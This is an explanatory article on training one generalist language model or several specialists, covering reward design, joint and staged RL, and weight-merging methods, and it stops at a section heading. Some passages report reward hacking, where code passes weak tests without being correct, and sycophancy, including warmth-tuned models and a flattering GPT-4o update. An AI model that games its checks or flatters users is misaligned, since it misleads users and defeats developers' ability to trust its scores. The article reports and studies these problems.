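# One generalist language model or many specialists: merging, adapters and routing

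## Why one model may need several kinds of training

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, the software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. People now ask the same model for proofs, code, fiction and conversation, and they judge the results by different standards. A developer can train one model on all of these tasks together, or train a separate model for each and then either merge them into one or keep them separate and choose between them. Researchers disagree about which works best, in large part because a tendency that helps with one task can hurt in another.

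If one person in a thousand has a disease, and a screening test catches every case but also flags 5% of healthy people, then someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill, because there are about 50 false positives for every true one. A user might ask for a proof of this, a program that computes the figure for any disease, or a short story about a woman waiting for her second test. Or the user might write, as a worried friend would, that their first test came back positive and they can't sleep.

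The proof has to derive the number from stated assumptions, and a "probably" in the middle of it is a gap. The program has to return the right number for every valid input, and it can be just four lines long. The story needs invented details such as a clinic, a nurse and a bus ride home, but invention in the proof produces a lemma that doesn't exist, and in the program a call to a function that no library contains. Unlike the proof, the reply to the worried friend needs a hedge, since 2% is not zero and the model doesn't know this person's history. It also needs more than the arithmetic, which would be accurate but wouldn't help the friend.

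Training can push a model towards one of these habits everywhere. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits doubt. Always guessing does little harm on competition problems, but it is a bad habit when answering the person waiting on a second test.

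Training a model to produce more diverse output can also make it less precise. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), which trains models for creative association, reports this trade-off and warns against using the resulting models for medical or legal advice. Ordinary training after the pretraining stage seems to make prose more predictable instead. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares models with professional writers by negative log-likelihood, a standard measure of how surprising a text is. For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, the ratio of the professionals' figure to the model's rose from 2.21 before instruction tuning to 3.90 after it.

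The case of the worried friend has the best experimental evidence. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on real conversations with the replies rewritten to sound warmer. The warm models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. Fine-tuning three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same conversations did no comparable damage, so fine-tuning itself is unlikely to be the cause. Scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, except in the smallest model, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed the problem.

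### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers train a model in stages. In *pretraining* the network processes an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network) to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. Formally, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for everything before it.

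*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 or 100 billion more so they could handle long documents. For the larger model, with 32 billion weights, these stages took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and everything afterwards took about nine. A developer who wants five specialists can therefore pretrain once and train each specialist from the resulting model.

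Pretraining produces a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but may respond to a question with more questions, because some documents continue that way. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) addresses this by training the model on example answers, using the same loss as pretraining. These examples usually come from many domains already. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a comparison of ways to combine domains, fine-tuned a small model on 14 million examples, about 31% of them chat, 28% code and 21% mathematics.

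A model that no longer benefits from imitating good answers can still improve through another kind of training. Ettinger and colleagues trained a development version of their 7-billion-weight model to reproduce answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, and its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. They then used preference tuning, in which they paired the strong model's answers with those of a far weaker one and trained their model to prefer the better answer in each pair. The average rose to 72.9. They guess that the model had already learned from better examples than these, so copying them could only make it worse, but it could still learn from the contrast between good and bad answers.

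*Reinforcement learning* (RL) goes further, because the model learns from its own answers. Papers on RL call the model a *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token, and training adjusts the rule so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to the same prompt $x$, and some scoring procedure gives each a reward $r$. In the version that Ettinger and colleagues used, each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

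$$A_i = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x, y_j)$$

The update then makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two answers out of eight pass a test worth one point, those two get +0.75 and the other six get −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the Olmo team discards such groups. SFT lacks the negative half of the update. Lambert says in *Q&A 3*, a lecture on post-training, that RL learns from its own mistakes, "which SFT structurally cannot do".

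### Where the reward comes from

Everything now depends on the score, and the four answers about the medical test need different ways of getting one.

Mathematics and code can be checked automatically. A program can compare a final answer with a known one and return 1 or 0, and a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle can verify each step of a formal proof. Unit tests, which are small programs that run the model's code on known inputs, can confirm that it returns the right outputs. Researchers call a reward based on such checks a *verifiable reward*. Some mathematical answers are harder to check than others. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) separates problems that a simple rule can grade from those that require some reasoning to recognize that two expressions are equivalent.

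Such feedback does not eliminate reward hacking, the practice of earning the score without doing the task, although *To Mix or To Merge* says it does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that code can pass a weak set of tests without being correct. For example, a program for the medical test problem that always returned 0.02 would pass if the only test case used the numbers above. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a check also leaves open what else to reward, such as style or length.

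For work with several requirements and no single right answer, developers write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that another language model applies as judge. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual formula. Each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, the judge returns $c_j = 1$ if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

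They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. A rubric for the worried friend might have one essential criterion (most people with this result are healthy), two important ones (take the second test and acknowledge the fear) and one pitfall (don't promise that all is well). A reply that meets all of them except acknowledging the fear scores 2.6 out of 3.3, or 0.79.

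On a set of medical conversations, the Gunjal team's best model trained with rubrics scored 35.9%, against 23.9% for one trained on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10. The judge for the best model saw the rubric but gave a single overall score, so the weighted sum, though more transparent, may not be more effective. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise bad reasoning steps which a right-or-wrong reward would miss.

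The judge is the weak point. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested two families of small models as judges of short stories. They found that training made the models more swayed by a story's length and by which of two stories came first, neither of which has anything to do with how good the story is.

*Human preference* is the broadest source. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model, $r_\phi$, to predict their choices. RL from human feedback (RLHF) then maximises

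$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the one it started as, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that moves far enough will produce answers that the reward model overrates. When automatic checks supply the reward instead, Lambert says, developers often drop the term.

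Preference data can be used for almost any task, but people don't always prefer what is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the problem to a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

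How developers grade a model's answers depends on the domain. According to *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), they use checkable answers for mathematics, run code in a sandbox for software engineering, and apply rubrics to creative writing and instruction following. But they don't all grade a given domain the same way. The Olmo team checks instruction following with small programs, which works when the instruction is something like a word limit, and has a judge model score open-ended chat between 0 and 1. Evaluations of writing, too, tend to use comparisons instead of scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, counts wins, losses and ties against a rival model.

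The easily checked domains give the cleanest training signal. A checker always gives the same answer the same score, and padding an answer doesn't raise it. But the signal covers only what the checker tests. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares copies of one small base model trained with the same algorithm and number of prompts, but with different prompts and rewards. On a standard mathematics test, where the base model scored 71.6%, a copy trained on mathematics with a checker scored 79.8% and a copy trained on chat with a reward model scored 79.2%. In open-ended conversation, a judge preferred the checker-trained copy's answers to a fixed rival's 29.9% of the time, and the chat-trained copy's 61.2% of the time. The judge was also a language model and may share some of the reward model's preferences, but those probably don't explain the whole gap. Developers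 also have limited time. TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘screwed up’ the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed GPT-5.2's hard-to-read prose to a decision to concentrate on reasoning and coding.

Combining several rewards in one training run requires care with their scales. When Yin and colleagues mixed chat with mathematics whose answers were checked, they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the checker's scale. Developers have to choose this number, and it affects how strongly each domain influences the shared weights.

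### Five ways to serve every domain

A *specialist* is a model that a developer has trained further on one domain, such as mathematics or code, from a shared starting model. A *generalist* is a single model meant to serve every domain. If the starting model has weights $\theta_0$ and the specialist for domain $d$ has weights $\theta_d$, the difference

$$\tau_d = \theta_d - \theta_0$$

is the specialist's *task vector*: a list of how much the extra training changed each weight.

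*Interference* is a loss in one domain caused by training on another. The warm models' wrong medical answers are an example. The opposite is *transfer*. In *To Mix or To Merge*, RL on mathematics raised a model's score on a hard science test from 42.68 to 58.46, while the specialist trained on science scored 53.79.

There are five main ways to go from here.

| Option | What the developer trains | What gets combined | Models served |
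|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | One generalist, on all domains | Training data and rewards | One |
| Weight merging | One specialist per domain | The specialists' weights, by arithmetic | One |
| Distillation | One specialist per domain, then a student model | The specialists' token-by-token scores of the student's answers | One |
| Adapters | A small set of added weights per task, on a frozen base model | The base and one adapter, when a request needs it | One base, many adapters |
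| Routing | Several models or expert modules, and a router that chooses among them | Nothing in the weights; the router picks for each request or token | Several models, or one network with many modules |

These are pure types, and some training recipes only partly match them. Some developers train a single model on the domains one after another, which Ma and colleagues call cascade RL. This is closest to the first row because the result is still one model trained on all the domains. Lambert describes industrial recipes that fork a model into specialists, merge them and then continue training.

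The case for each option depends on three questions. The first is whether the kinds of training interfere enough to matter. If mathematics, code and conversation mostly help one another, there is little reason to train them separately. The second is how much of a specialist's improvement survives in a combined model. The usual measure is *retained gain*. If the starting model scores 40 on a test, the specialist 60 and the combined model 55, the retained gain is 15 of the 20 points, or 75%. The third is how far the results of testing one *variant* for harmful behaviour hold for the others. Every specialist, merge or base model with an adapter is a variant, meaning a version that can be used separately.

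## The case for training one model on everything

A developer who wants one model for proofs, code, fiction and conversation can train it on all of them. When the training is reinforcement learning, this is usually called *joint RL* (some papers call it Mix RL or multi-task RL). A single run uses prompts from every domain and scores each answer with the reward for its domain. Joint RL needs no specialists and no method for combining them, so the alternatives have to outperform it by enough to justify the extra work.

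### How joint RL works

Suppose domain $d$ has a set of prompts $D_d$ and a reward $r_d$, and the developer gives it a share $p_d$ of the training. The run looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise the average reward across domains, a goal that Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Thinker*, write in essentially this form:

$$\max_\theta \; \sum_d p_d \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_d,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_d(x, y)\big]$$

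Each training step then goes like this:

1. The training software draws a batch of prompts, and each domain gets its share of the batch.
2. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to each prompt.
3. The software sends each answer to the scorer for that prompt's domain. In the *Omni-Thinker* experiments a checker marked mathematics and code right or wrong, and string matching did the same for factual questions. For creative writing, a judge model compared pairs of texts and returned a win, a tie or a loss.
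4. The software works out each answer's advantage. As in the version of GRPO described earlier, it subtracts the group's mean reward, $\mu_x$, but it then also divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma_x$:
$$A_i = \frac{r_d(x, y_i) - \mu_x}{\sigma_x}$$
5. The software updates the weights. There is only one set of them, so the adjustments from all the domains add up, and where two domains pull a weight in opposite directions they partly cancel.

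Dividing by $\sigma_x$ is useful in joint RL because different domains have rewards on different scales. If two of eight programs pass their tests and score 1 while the rest score 0, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. If a reward model gives two of eight stories 30 points and the rest 10, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, so the larger reward scale doesn't give the stories more influence on training than the programs. But the division also enlarges trivial differences. Eight stories that all score between 20.0 and 20.1 can still produce large advantages, even if the gaps between them are only noise.

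The shares $p_d$ determine how much practice each domain gets. In *To Mix or To Merge*, a joint run on a small model lasted 1,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 16 answers to each prompt, or 2,048 answers per step. The prompts came from a pool of 87,699. If the software draws from the pool at random, a domain's average share of the batch is its share of the pool:

| Domain | Prompts in the pool | Average number in a batch of 128 | Prompts practised in 1,000 steps |
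|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22,056 | 32 | about 32,200 |
| Science | 19,670 | 29 | about 28,700 |
| Coding | 19,169 | 28 | about 28,000 |
| Instruction following | 16,575 | 24 | about 24,200 |
| Tool use | 10,229 | 15 | about 14,900 |

A developer who wanted 32 tool-use prompts in each batch would have to remove 17 prompts from the other domains or use a larger batch. The tool-use specialist in the same study trained on tool use alone for 400 steps, or 51,200 prompts, more than three times as many as the generalist got. The generalist still scored slightly higher on the tool-use test, 60.74 to 59.14.

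The number of prompts is only a rough guide to how much a model learns. If the model already solves half of the tool-use prompts every time, only seven or eight of those 15 prompts contribute to its learning, because it learns nothing from groups with equal rewards. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA on one of its open models, describes filtering out prompts that the model consistently got right before RL began and sorting the rest by difficulty. The team also found that a small share of the prompts can be enough for some things. They set 2% of the prompts, later 1%, to a mode that uses less reasoning, and that mode improved on a wide set of benchmarks.

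Finding a good mixture can take a lot of trial and error. *Open-MOPD* (2026) notes that the mixture can strongly affect the final model. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a team that had good specialists and wanted one model. The team considered joint RL with a carefully tuned balance, but found that it did not easily perform well in every domain and chose distillation instead.

### Training the domains one after another

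The other way to train a single model is Cascade RL, which trains on one domain at a time. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's full recipe, which started with human preferences, then moved to instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and finally software engineering, so that general training came before specialised training.

The reasons for training in separate stages are partly practical. Checking a mathematical answer is almost instant, but checking one batch of code took the team 1,172 seconds at first, and 416 after they reorganised the process. In a mixed batch, the mathematical answers may have to wait until the code has been checked. Separate stages also let the developer choose settings for each domain, such as a limit of 12,000 tokens per answer for the preference stage and up to 48,000 for code.

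The risk is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which later training overwrites what earlier training taught. Wang and colleagues argue that RL is fairly resistant to it. The model trains on its own answers, so old habits that are still useful keep appearing and being rewarded, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the old examples are gone. RL also doesn't train the model to match any particular wording. And the rewards for different domains are mostly compatible, since hardly any domain rewards rambling or invented facts. Wang and colleagues accept that forgetting can still happen when two rewards conflict sharply, especially if the prompts look alike. They therefore kept mathematics out of the preference stage, where early experiments showed that including it lowered the score on a mathematics test by 2%.

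Their scores for an 8-billion-weight model after successive stages mostly support the argument, with one large exception:

| Test | Before RL | After preferences | After instruction following | After mathematics | After code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions (IFEval) | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 |
| Chat, scored by a judge (ArenaHard) | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
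| Programming (LiveCodeBench v5) | 59.6 | 70.3 | 69.0 | 71.2 | 74.3 |

The preference stage lowered the model's score on strict instructions by 20.8 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to similar prompts in the two domains and a reward model whose scores can conflict with a user's exact constraints. The next stage more than recovered the loss. Using only a simple checker as its reward would have done other damage, because a bad summary of under 300 words passes a length test as easily as a good one. So they gave an answer 0 points if it broke the instructions, and otherwise 1 point plus a bonus of up to 1 from the preference reward model. In effect, this added a little joint RL to the cascade, since the stage rewarded instruction following and preference together.

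The best order of stages seems to depend on more than the domains themselves. Wang and colleagues tried putting instruction following before preferences and got much worse results. Three months later, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used that order in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, because with a different kind of reward model the preference stage hardly affected instruction following. Li and colleagues predict a good order by training a copy of the model on each domain alone, measuring how this changes its accuracy in the others, and using those figures to estimate how much each order would lose. They predicted code, mathematics, factual questions and then writing, and the resulting model beat joint training by 6.2% on average. However, the method needs a separate training run for every domain, and avoiding those runs is one of the main reasons to train a single model.

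Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, used the same order on a different small model, and joint training averaged higher than training in stages, at 65.62 against 64.25. Most of the loss from training in stages was in mathematics, where the score fell from 66.49 after its own stage to 59.90 after the stage on factual questions and 57.66 after creative writing. A short refresher on mathematics brought it back to 66.04 and gave the highest average of all, 66.39. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap of about one point between the averages could easily be chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the fall of nearly nine points in mathematics.

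NVIDIA published conflicting advice in December 2025. Wang and colleagues recommended a cascade, but *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reported that training on all tasks at once was more stable, less prone to reward hacking and better overall than the company's earlier staged training. That paper shows scores rising steadily during a joint run but doesn't compare it with a staged run, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The reports on individual models also support joint training. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a fairly short RL run matched or beat a heavily fine-tuned version of the model in every domain tested. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports stable gains from training on 21 kinds of task together, and severe losses on other benchmarks from training on only one. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one joint run that covers many areas, including mathematics, code, chat, safety and office work.

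Since then the two approaches have moved closer together. Yang and colleagues' cascade includes a joint stage in which each 128-prompt batch is about 55% multiple-choice science, 30% tool use and 15% structured output. They combined these because no benchmark got worse and the answers took similar amounts of time to write and check. They kept training on long documents separate because mixing in other domains at that point hurt unrelated benchmarks. They also added a distillation stage to recover skills that had weakened. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) starts instead with joint RL, in which the software sends each answer to its own checker or reward model. For the larger model, Super, NVIDIA then trained specialists from the joint model and distilled them back into it. The smaller model, Lightning, went through neither step.

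### What a single model offers

The most ambitious argument for a generalist is that skills transfer between domains. Joint training can use this transfer from the first step, while a specialist trained alone learns only from its own domain's data.

Real requests can also span several domains. Someone might ask for a program that calculates the chance of illness after a positive screening test, and a short note explaining the result to a frightened friend. A code specialist may get the program right but write the note badly. Two specialists would need some way to divide the request and combine their work, and the note would have to give the same probability as the program. A generalist can write both in one answer. This argument is somewhat weaker for joint RL than it looks, though, because each training prompt in the usual set-up belongs to one domain and has one reward, so the model may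 rarely practise coding and consolation together.

Training one model also saves the developer work. Joint RL can start directly from the fine-tuned model, with no specialists to train first. In *To Mix or To Merge*, it gave results comparable to merging specialists while using 58.3% as much computing time. The developer also has only one model to test. With five specialists, the developer has to check each of them for false medical claims, flattery and dangerous advice, and then check the system that combines them. With one model, all of that effort can go into the version that people will use.

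Training one model on everything also makes mistakes harder to contain. If a new round of training improves the model's code but worsens its prose, every user gets both changes, and the developer can't restore the old prose without changing weights the model also uses for code. Adding a new domain late brings back the problem of forgetting, unless the developer repeats some of the earlier training.

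### OpenAI's Codex line and GPT-5.4

OpenAI moved from a specialist coding model back to a generalist. It had kept a separate line of coding models, called Codex, alongside its general models. In March 2026 it released GPT-5.4, which it described as its first mainline reasoning model to include the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it chose the name partly to make it simpler to choose a model in its coding product, which is also called Codex.

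GPT-5.4, the general model, kept most of the ability of the specialist, GPT-5.3-Codex. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% and GPT-5.3-Codex 56.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, GPT-5.4 scored lower, at 75.1% against 77.3%. The previous general model, GPT-5.2, had scored 62.2%. If GPT-5.2 counts as the starting point, which OpenAI doesn't confirm, GPT-5.4 retained about 85% of the specialist's gain. GPT-5.4 was also much better on GDPval, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, where it matched or beat human professionals in 83.0% of comparisons, against 70.9% for the Codex model.

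OpenAI did not explain how it combined the two. It may have used joint RL, distilled the Codex model into the new one, merged weights, or trained a new model on the data behind both. The release is good evidence that OpenAI preferred to offer one product for coding and general work, but it isn't evidence that joint RL is the best way to build one. OpenAI also still had separate Instant and Thinking models, much as GPT-5 had routed requests between a fast model and a reasoning model, and it expected Instant and Thinking to develop at different speeds.

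### Whether GPT-5.2's writing suffered from interference or neglect

At a developer event in January 2026, a questioner compared GPT-5.2's prose unfavourably with GPT-4.5's. Sam Altman blamed OpenAI's concentration on reasoning and code, adding that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another", according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He still expected the future to belong mostly to very good general-purpose models, and thought that even a model meant for coding should write well.

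Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, asks whether skill in one domain will start to come at the expense of others. Such interference would mean that training on code had itself damaged the writing, however much the company also worked on prose. Altman instead describes neglect, in which writing got worse, or failed to keep up, because few people and little training went into it. A company can fix neglect by working more on writing, while interference might require a separate model.

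To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to train two versions with the same amount of work on writing and different amounts on code, and it has published no such experiment. The comparison with GPT-4.5 can't settle the question either. OpenAI had promoted that model for natural conversation and writing from the start, so the two models differed in much more than the amount of code training.

Ding and colleagues' small model is a rough substitute. Its writing score was 82.44 before RL. Training on code alone left the score at 82.40, mathematics alone lowered it to 81.38, writing alone raised it to 86.24, and joint training on everything raised it to 86.97. In that experiment, code and mathematics did little harm to the writing, and the model missed most of the possible gain only when writing was left out. A language model judged the writing and may not have penalized the kind of prose that GPT-5.2's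 users complained about. Still, together with Altman's explanation, these results make neglect of writing the more likely cause.

However, some domains can be neglected when there is only one model. Every domain competes for space in the training batch and for the attention of the people who collect prompts and design rewards. Writing is likely to get less of both because prose is harder to score than code. A team responsible for a specialist writing model would at least work only on writing.

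### Generalists and proof specialists

Recent laboratory reports give reasons to doubt that a generalist model must lose to specialists in the most demanding fields. Wang and colleagues compared their general-purpose models with DeepSWE-32B, another team's model specialised for software engineering. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs, the specialist solved 42.2% of the problems. The general model with 14 billion weights, less than half the specialist's size, solved 43.1%. The 0.9-point gap is too small to show that the generalist is better, but the generalist plainly wasn't far behind.

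Proofs are a harder case, because a right final answer isn't enough. Yang and colleagues gave their 30-billion-parameter general model the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. It got full marks on five problems and no points on the sixth. A former gold medallist graded the proofs, except for one long argument in coordinate geometry, which a language model graded using a reference solution. The same weights also scored 78.7 on a creative writing benchmark, where Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a rival of similar size, scored 66.3. The model did worse than the rival on SWE-bench Verified, where it solved 50.2% of the problems and the rival solved 69.2%.

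Before RL, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned this generalist on 816,000 examples of writing and checking proofs, all generated by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a model with more than twenty times as many weights. The examples of checking may have been important. *To Mix or To Merge* found that joint RL with rewards for correct results severely weakened a model's ability to verify the steps of its reasoning, even though its scores on final answers were high. A developer who wants one model to write sound proofs probably has to train it on proofs directly rather than rely on training on answers.

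## The case for averaging the weights of specialists

A developer can avoid balancing every domain in one training run by training specialists separately and then merging their weights, with no further training. The merged model has the same number of weights as each specialist, so it takes no more compute to run than one of them.

A model with only two weights is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it starts at $\theta_0 = (1, 1)$, that training on mathematics moves it to $(1.4, 0.9)$, and that training on writing moves it to $(0.8, 1.5)$. The task vectors are then

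$$\tau_{\text{maths}} = (0.4, -0.1), \qquad \tau_{\text{writing}} = (-0.2, 0.5)$$

Each specialist made one large change and one small one, and on both weights the two specialists moved in opposite directions.

### How the methods developed in 2022 and 2023

*Model soups* combine models trained for the same task. Developers often fine-tune many copies of a model with different settings, keep the best copy and throw the rest away. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the copies instead. For a chosen set $S$ of copies, the soup is

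$$\theta_S = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP, an image model, to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard test. Averaging the weights of all 72 produced a model that scored 79.97%, slightly less than the best single copy at 80.38%. A more selective average, called a "greedy soup", scored 81.03%. To make one, the developer ranks the copies by accuracy on held-out data, adds them to the average one at a time, and keeps each addition only if the average's accuracy doesn't fall. Running many copies on every image and averaging their outputs scored 81.19%, but this multiplies the computation needed for each image by the number of copies.

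Specialists from different domains are harder to average, because the result has to keep skills that only one of them learned. In the two-weight example, the plain average is $(1.1, 1.2)$. The mathematics specialist had raised the first weight by 0.4, and the merged model raises it by only 0.1. Part of that loss has nothing to do with conflict between the domains. For $N$ specialists,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d} \theta_d = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d} \tau_d$$

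so the average keeps only $1/N$ of each task vector. With eight specialists, the mathematics specialist's change of 0.4 would shrink to 0.05 even if the other seven had left that weight alone. Opposing changes also cancel. Yang, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Orthogonal Model Merging*, point out that the average of several changes is always shorter than the changes are on average, unless they all point the same way, and that this pulls the merged model back towards its starting point. In the example, the two task vectors have lengths of 0.41 and 0.54, but their average has a length of only 0.22.

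*Task arithmetic* lets the developer choose how far to move. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, add the task vectors together and multiply the sum by a scale $\lambda$, which they choose by testing on held-out data:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_d \tau_d$$

A scale of $1/N$ gives the plain average again. At a scale of 0.6, the example gives $(1, 1) + 0.6 \times (0.2, 0.4) = (1.12, 1.24)$, which keeps 60% of each task vector instead of half. The scale can't simply be 1, because the sum gets longer as you add specialists. With eight task vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, a scale of 1 would move the model 2.8 times as far from its starting point as any one specialist. A scale of 0.4, a common default, would move it about 1.1 times as far.

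Ilharco and colleagues tested the method on eight image classification tasks. Merging two specialists kept 98.9% of their accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. These percentages overstate how much of the gain from fine-tuning survived merging, because they are shares of the specialists' full scores. The starting models already averaged between 48% and 65% on the eight tasks before fine-tuning.

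Adding up the vectors still lets opposing changes cancel. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identified two kinds of interference in a merge. One comes from changes that hardly matter. A model that kept only the largest 20% of its changes performed about as well as one that kept them all, but in an average the unimportant changes can still drown out another specialist's important one. The other comes from specialists that push the same weight in opposite directions. This happened even between two trimmed models, and it became more common as the number of models grew. Their method, TIES, deals with both in three steps:

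1. **Trim.** Keep the largest changes in each task vector, usually the top 20%, and set the rest to zero. Call the result $\hat\tau_d$.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight $p$, add up the trimmed changes and take the sign of the total: $\gamma^p = \operatorname{sgn}\big(\sum_d \hat\tau_d^{\,p}\big)$.
3. **Merge.** Average only the changes that have the elected sign. If $A^p$ is the set of specialists with such a change, then
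$$\tau^p = \frac{1}{|A^p|} \sum_{d \in A^p} \hat\tau_d^{\,p}, \qquad \theta = \theta_0 + \lambda \tau$$

A model with two weights is too small to trim sensibly, so this example skips that step. On the first weight, the changes are +0.4 and −0.2, which add up to +0.2, so the elected sign is positive. Only the mathematics specialist's change has that sign, so the merged change is +0.4. On the second weight, −0.1 and +0.5 add up to +0.4. The elected sign is again positive, so the merged change is the writing specialist's +0.5. With a scale of 1, the merged weights are $(1.4, 1.5)$.

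| Model | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 1 |
| Mathematics specialist | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Writing specialist | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain average | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Task arithmetic, scale 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| TIES without trimming, scale 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

TIES keeps both large changes in full and discards both small ones. This helps only if the small changes were unimportant, and TIES uses size as its only measure of importance.

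Yadav and colleagues' results on the language model T5-large show how much the choice of merging method can matter. The specialists averaged 88.8 on their own tasks. A plain average of their weights scored 59.6, task arithmetic 73.3 and TIES 76.9, the last two with settings tuned on held-out data. A single model trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1, more than 11 points above the best merge. On the smaller T5-base, with default settings, task arithmetic scored higher than TIES, 73.2 to 69.7.

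DARE, short for "drop and rescale", thins out the task vectors at random before another method merges them. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each change to zero with probability $p$ and divide the surviving changes by $1 - p$:

$$\hat\tau_d = \frac{(1 - m) \odot \tau_d}{1 - p}, \qquad m \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p)$$

Here $m$ is a random list of ones and zeros, with one entry for each weight, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The division keeps the expected change the same, since a fraction $1 - p$ of the changes are kept and each grows by a factor of $1/(1-p)$. If $p$ is one half, the mathematics specialist's vector becomes $(0.8, -0.2)$, $(0.8, 0)$, $(0, -0.2)$ or $(0, 0)$ with equal probability, and these average to the original $(0.4, -0.1)$. With only two weights, any single draw is far from the original, but in a real network each output adds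 up contributions from thousands of weights, so most of the errors cancel.

Dropping changes at random makes the specialists conflict less often when they are merged. If each change is dropped with probability $p = 0.9$, two specialists that both changed a weight will both keep their changes only 1% of the time. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the changes from fine-tuned language models with little effect, and up to 99% in a model with 70 billion weights. Without rescaling, dropping even 30% or 40% noticeably hurt performance. When they merged an instruction-following model with a mathematics specialist this way, the result scored 3.18% higher than the specialist on a test of school mathematics.

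Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap*, argue that one weight can serve several unrelated skills, so no rule applied weight by weight can separate them cleanly. They train an extra network to translate task vectors into a much larger set of features, merge the features, and translate the result back. On four conflicting tasks, this beat the best older method by 2.78%. Unlike plain merging, however, it requires some training and a small set of examples.

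### Why merged weights still work

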